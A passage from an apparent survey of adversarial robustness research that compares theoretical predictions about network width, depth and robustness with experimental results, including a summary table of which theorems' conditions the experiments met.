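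*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation adversarial training needs before a strong gradient-guided attack on a spam classifier succeeds at most 10% of the time. The classifiers are Pythia language models of different sizes. None reached this target when trained against a weaker attack based on random tokens. This agrees with the convergence theorem of Gao and colleagues, which guarantees robustness only to the attack used in training.

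Experiments that vary width and depth separately have used small networks. *Concave Certificates* (2026) trained fully connected networks on 1,000 adversarially perturbed MNIST images, with depths of 2, 4 and 6 and widths of 512 and 1,024. The gap between training and test performance did not grow sharply with depth or width, but doubling the width is a weak test of its effect.

Two other papers studied ordinary training. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), deeper networks for detecting computer intrusions were easier to fool at every attack size. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) reports that, in fully connected networks with 4 layers, the average distance to the decision boundary grew with width. With 8 layers it first fell and then rose, much like the curves Zhu and colleagues measured on MNIST. But training stopped at 99% training accuracy,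 which took the narrow networks up to seven epochs and the widest only two. When all the networks trained for seven epochs, the initial fall disappeared. Zhu and colleagues trained all their networks for the same number of epochs, so a stopping rule does not explain their peak, although it can produce a similar pattern.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many vision models and found that the success rate of attacks fell by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The attacks were random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, none of which follows the input gradient, so the result is closer to a measure of average robustness than of worst-case robustness.

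### Did the predictions fail, or were their conditions never met?

An experiment can refute a theorem's prediction only if it meets the theorem's conditions. Otherwise it tests whether the result extends beyond them. The experiments on image networks differ from the theory in several ways:

- They used the cross-entropy loss, while Zhu and colleagues assume squared loss.
- They used batch normalization, which most of the theorems leave out.
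- Shortcuts carry signals around the layers, so multiplying one factor per layer doesn't describe these networks.
- Data augmentation, such as random crops and flips, changes the training images in every epoch, while the kernel formulas assume fixed ones.
- Learning rates of up to 0.1 are far from the small steps in the proofs, and the tangent kernel does not stay fixed.
- The networks are too narrow. For 34 layers, $L^3$ is about 39,000, while the widest layers have 640 channels.
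- The attacks are too large. With constants set to 1, the width theorem of Wu and colleagues allows attacks of only a few trillionths of the input's length at this depth and width, compared with about 6% for an attack of 8/255.

| Prediction | Regime in which it was proved | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit on the input gradient grows as $\sqrt m$ (Wu and colleagues) | weights near their start, tiny attacks | WideResNet-34, width factors 1 to 10 | gradients grow, rate not tested; conditions not met |
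| Width stops mattering far above $L^3$ (Zhu and colleagues) | lazy training, squared loss | none wide enough | not tested |
| Smooth fits of noisy labels need about $nd$ parameters (Bubeck and Sellke) | any model that fits part of the noise | WideResNet-34, 1 to 68 million weights | gains level off early; the law sets only a minimum |
| Each layer removed lowers the Lipschitz bound (Huang and colleagues) | random weights, no shortcuts | 125 depth settings of WideResNet-34-10 | fails as a guide to trained networks; conditions not met |
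| Shortcuts prevent depth from blocking adversarial training (Kumano and colleagues) | very wide networks, early training | same 125 networks | consistent, but no comparison without shortcuts |
| Larger starting weights raise the limit on vulnerability (Ennadir and colleagues) | gradient descent on a smooth loss | two-layer graph networks, ordinary training | direction holds; not tested with adversarial training |
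| The initial kernel bounds error under attack (Wu, Liu and colleagues) | very wide networks near their start | 6,466 adversarially trained networks | scores are useful but do not measure the quantity in the bound |

The clearest failure is using Huang and colleagues' bound to decide where to remove layers, although the bound may still hold for random weights. For the law of robustness, $nd$ is about 154 million for CIFAR-10, more than twice the number of weights in the largest network in the scaling test. Accuracy under attack had nearly stopped rising at 17 million weights, so the law does not explain why it levelled off.
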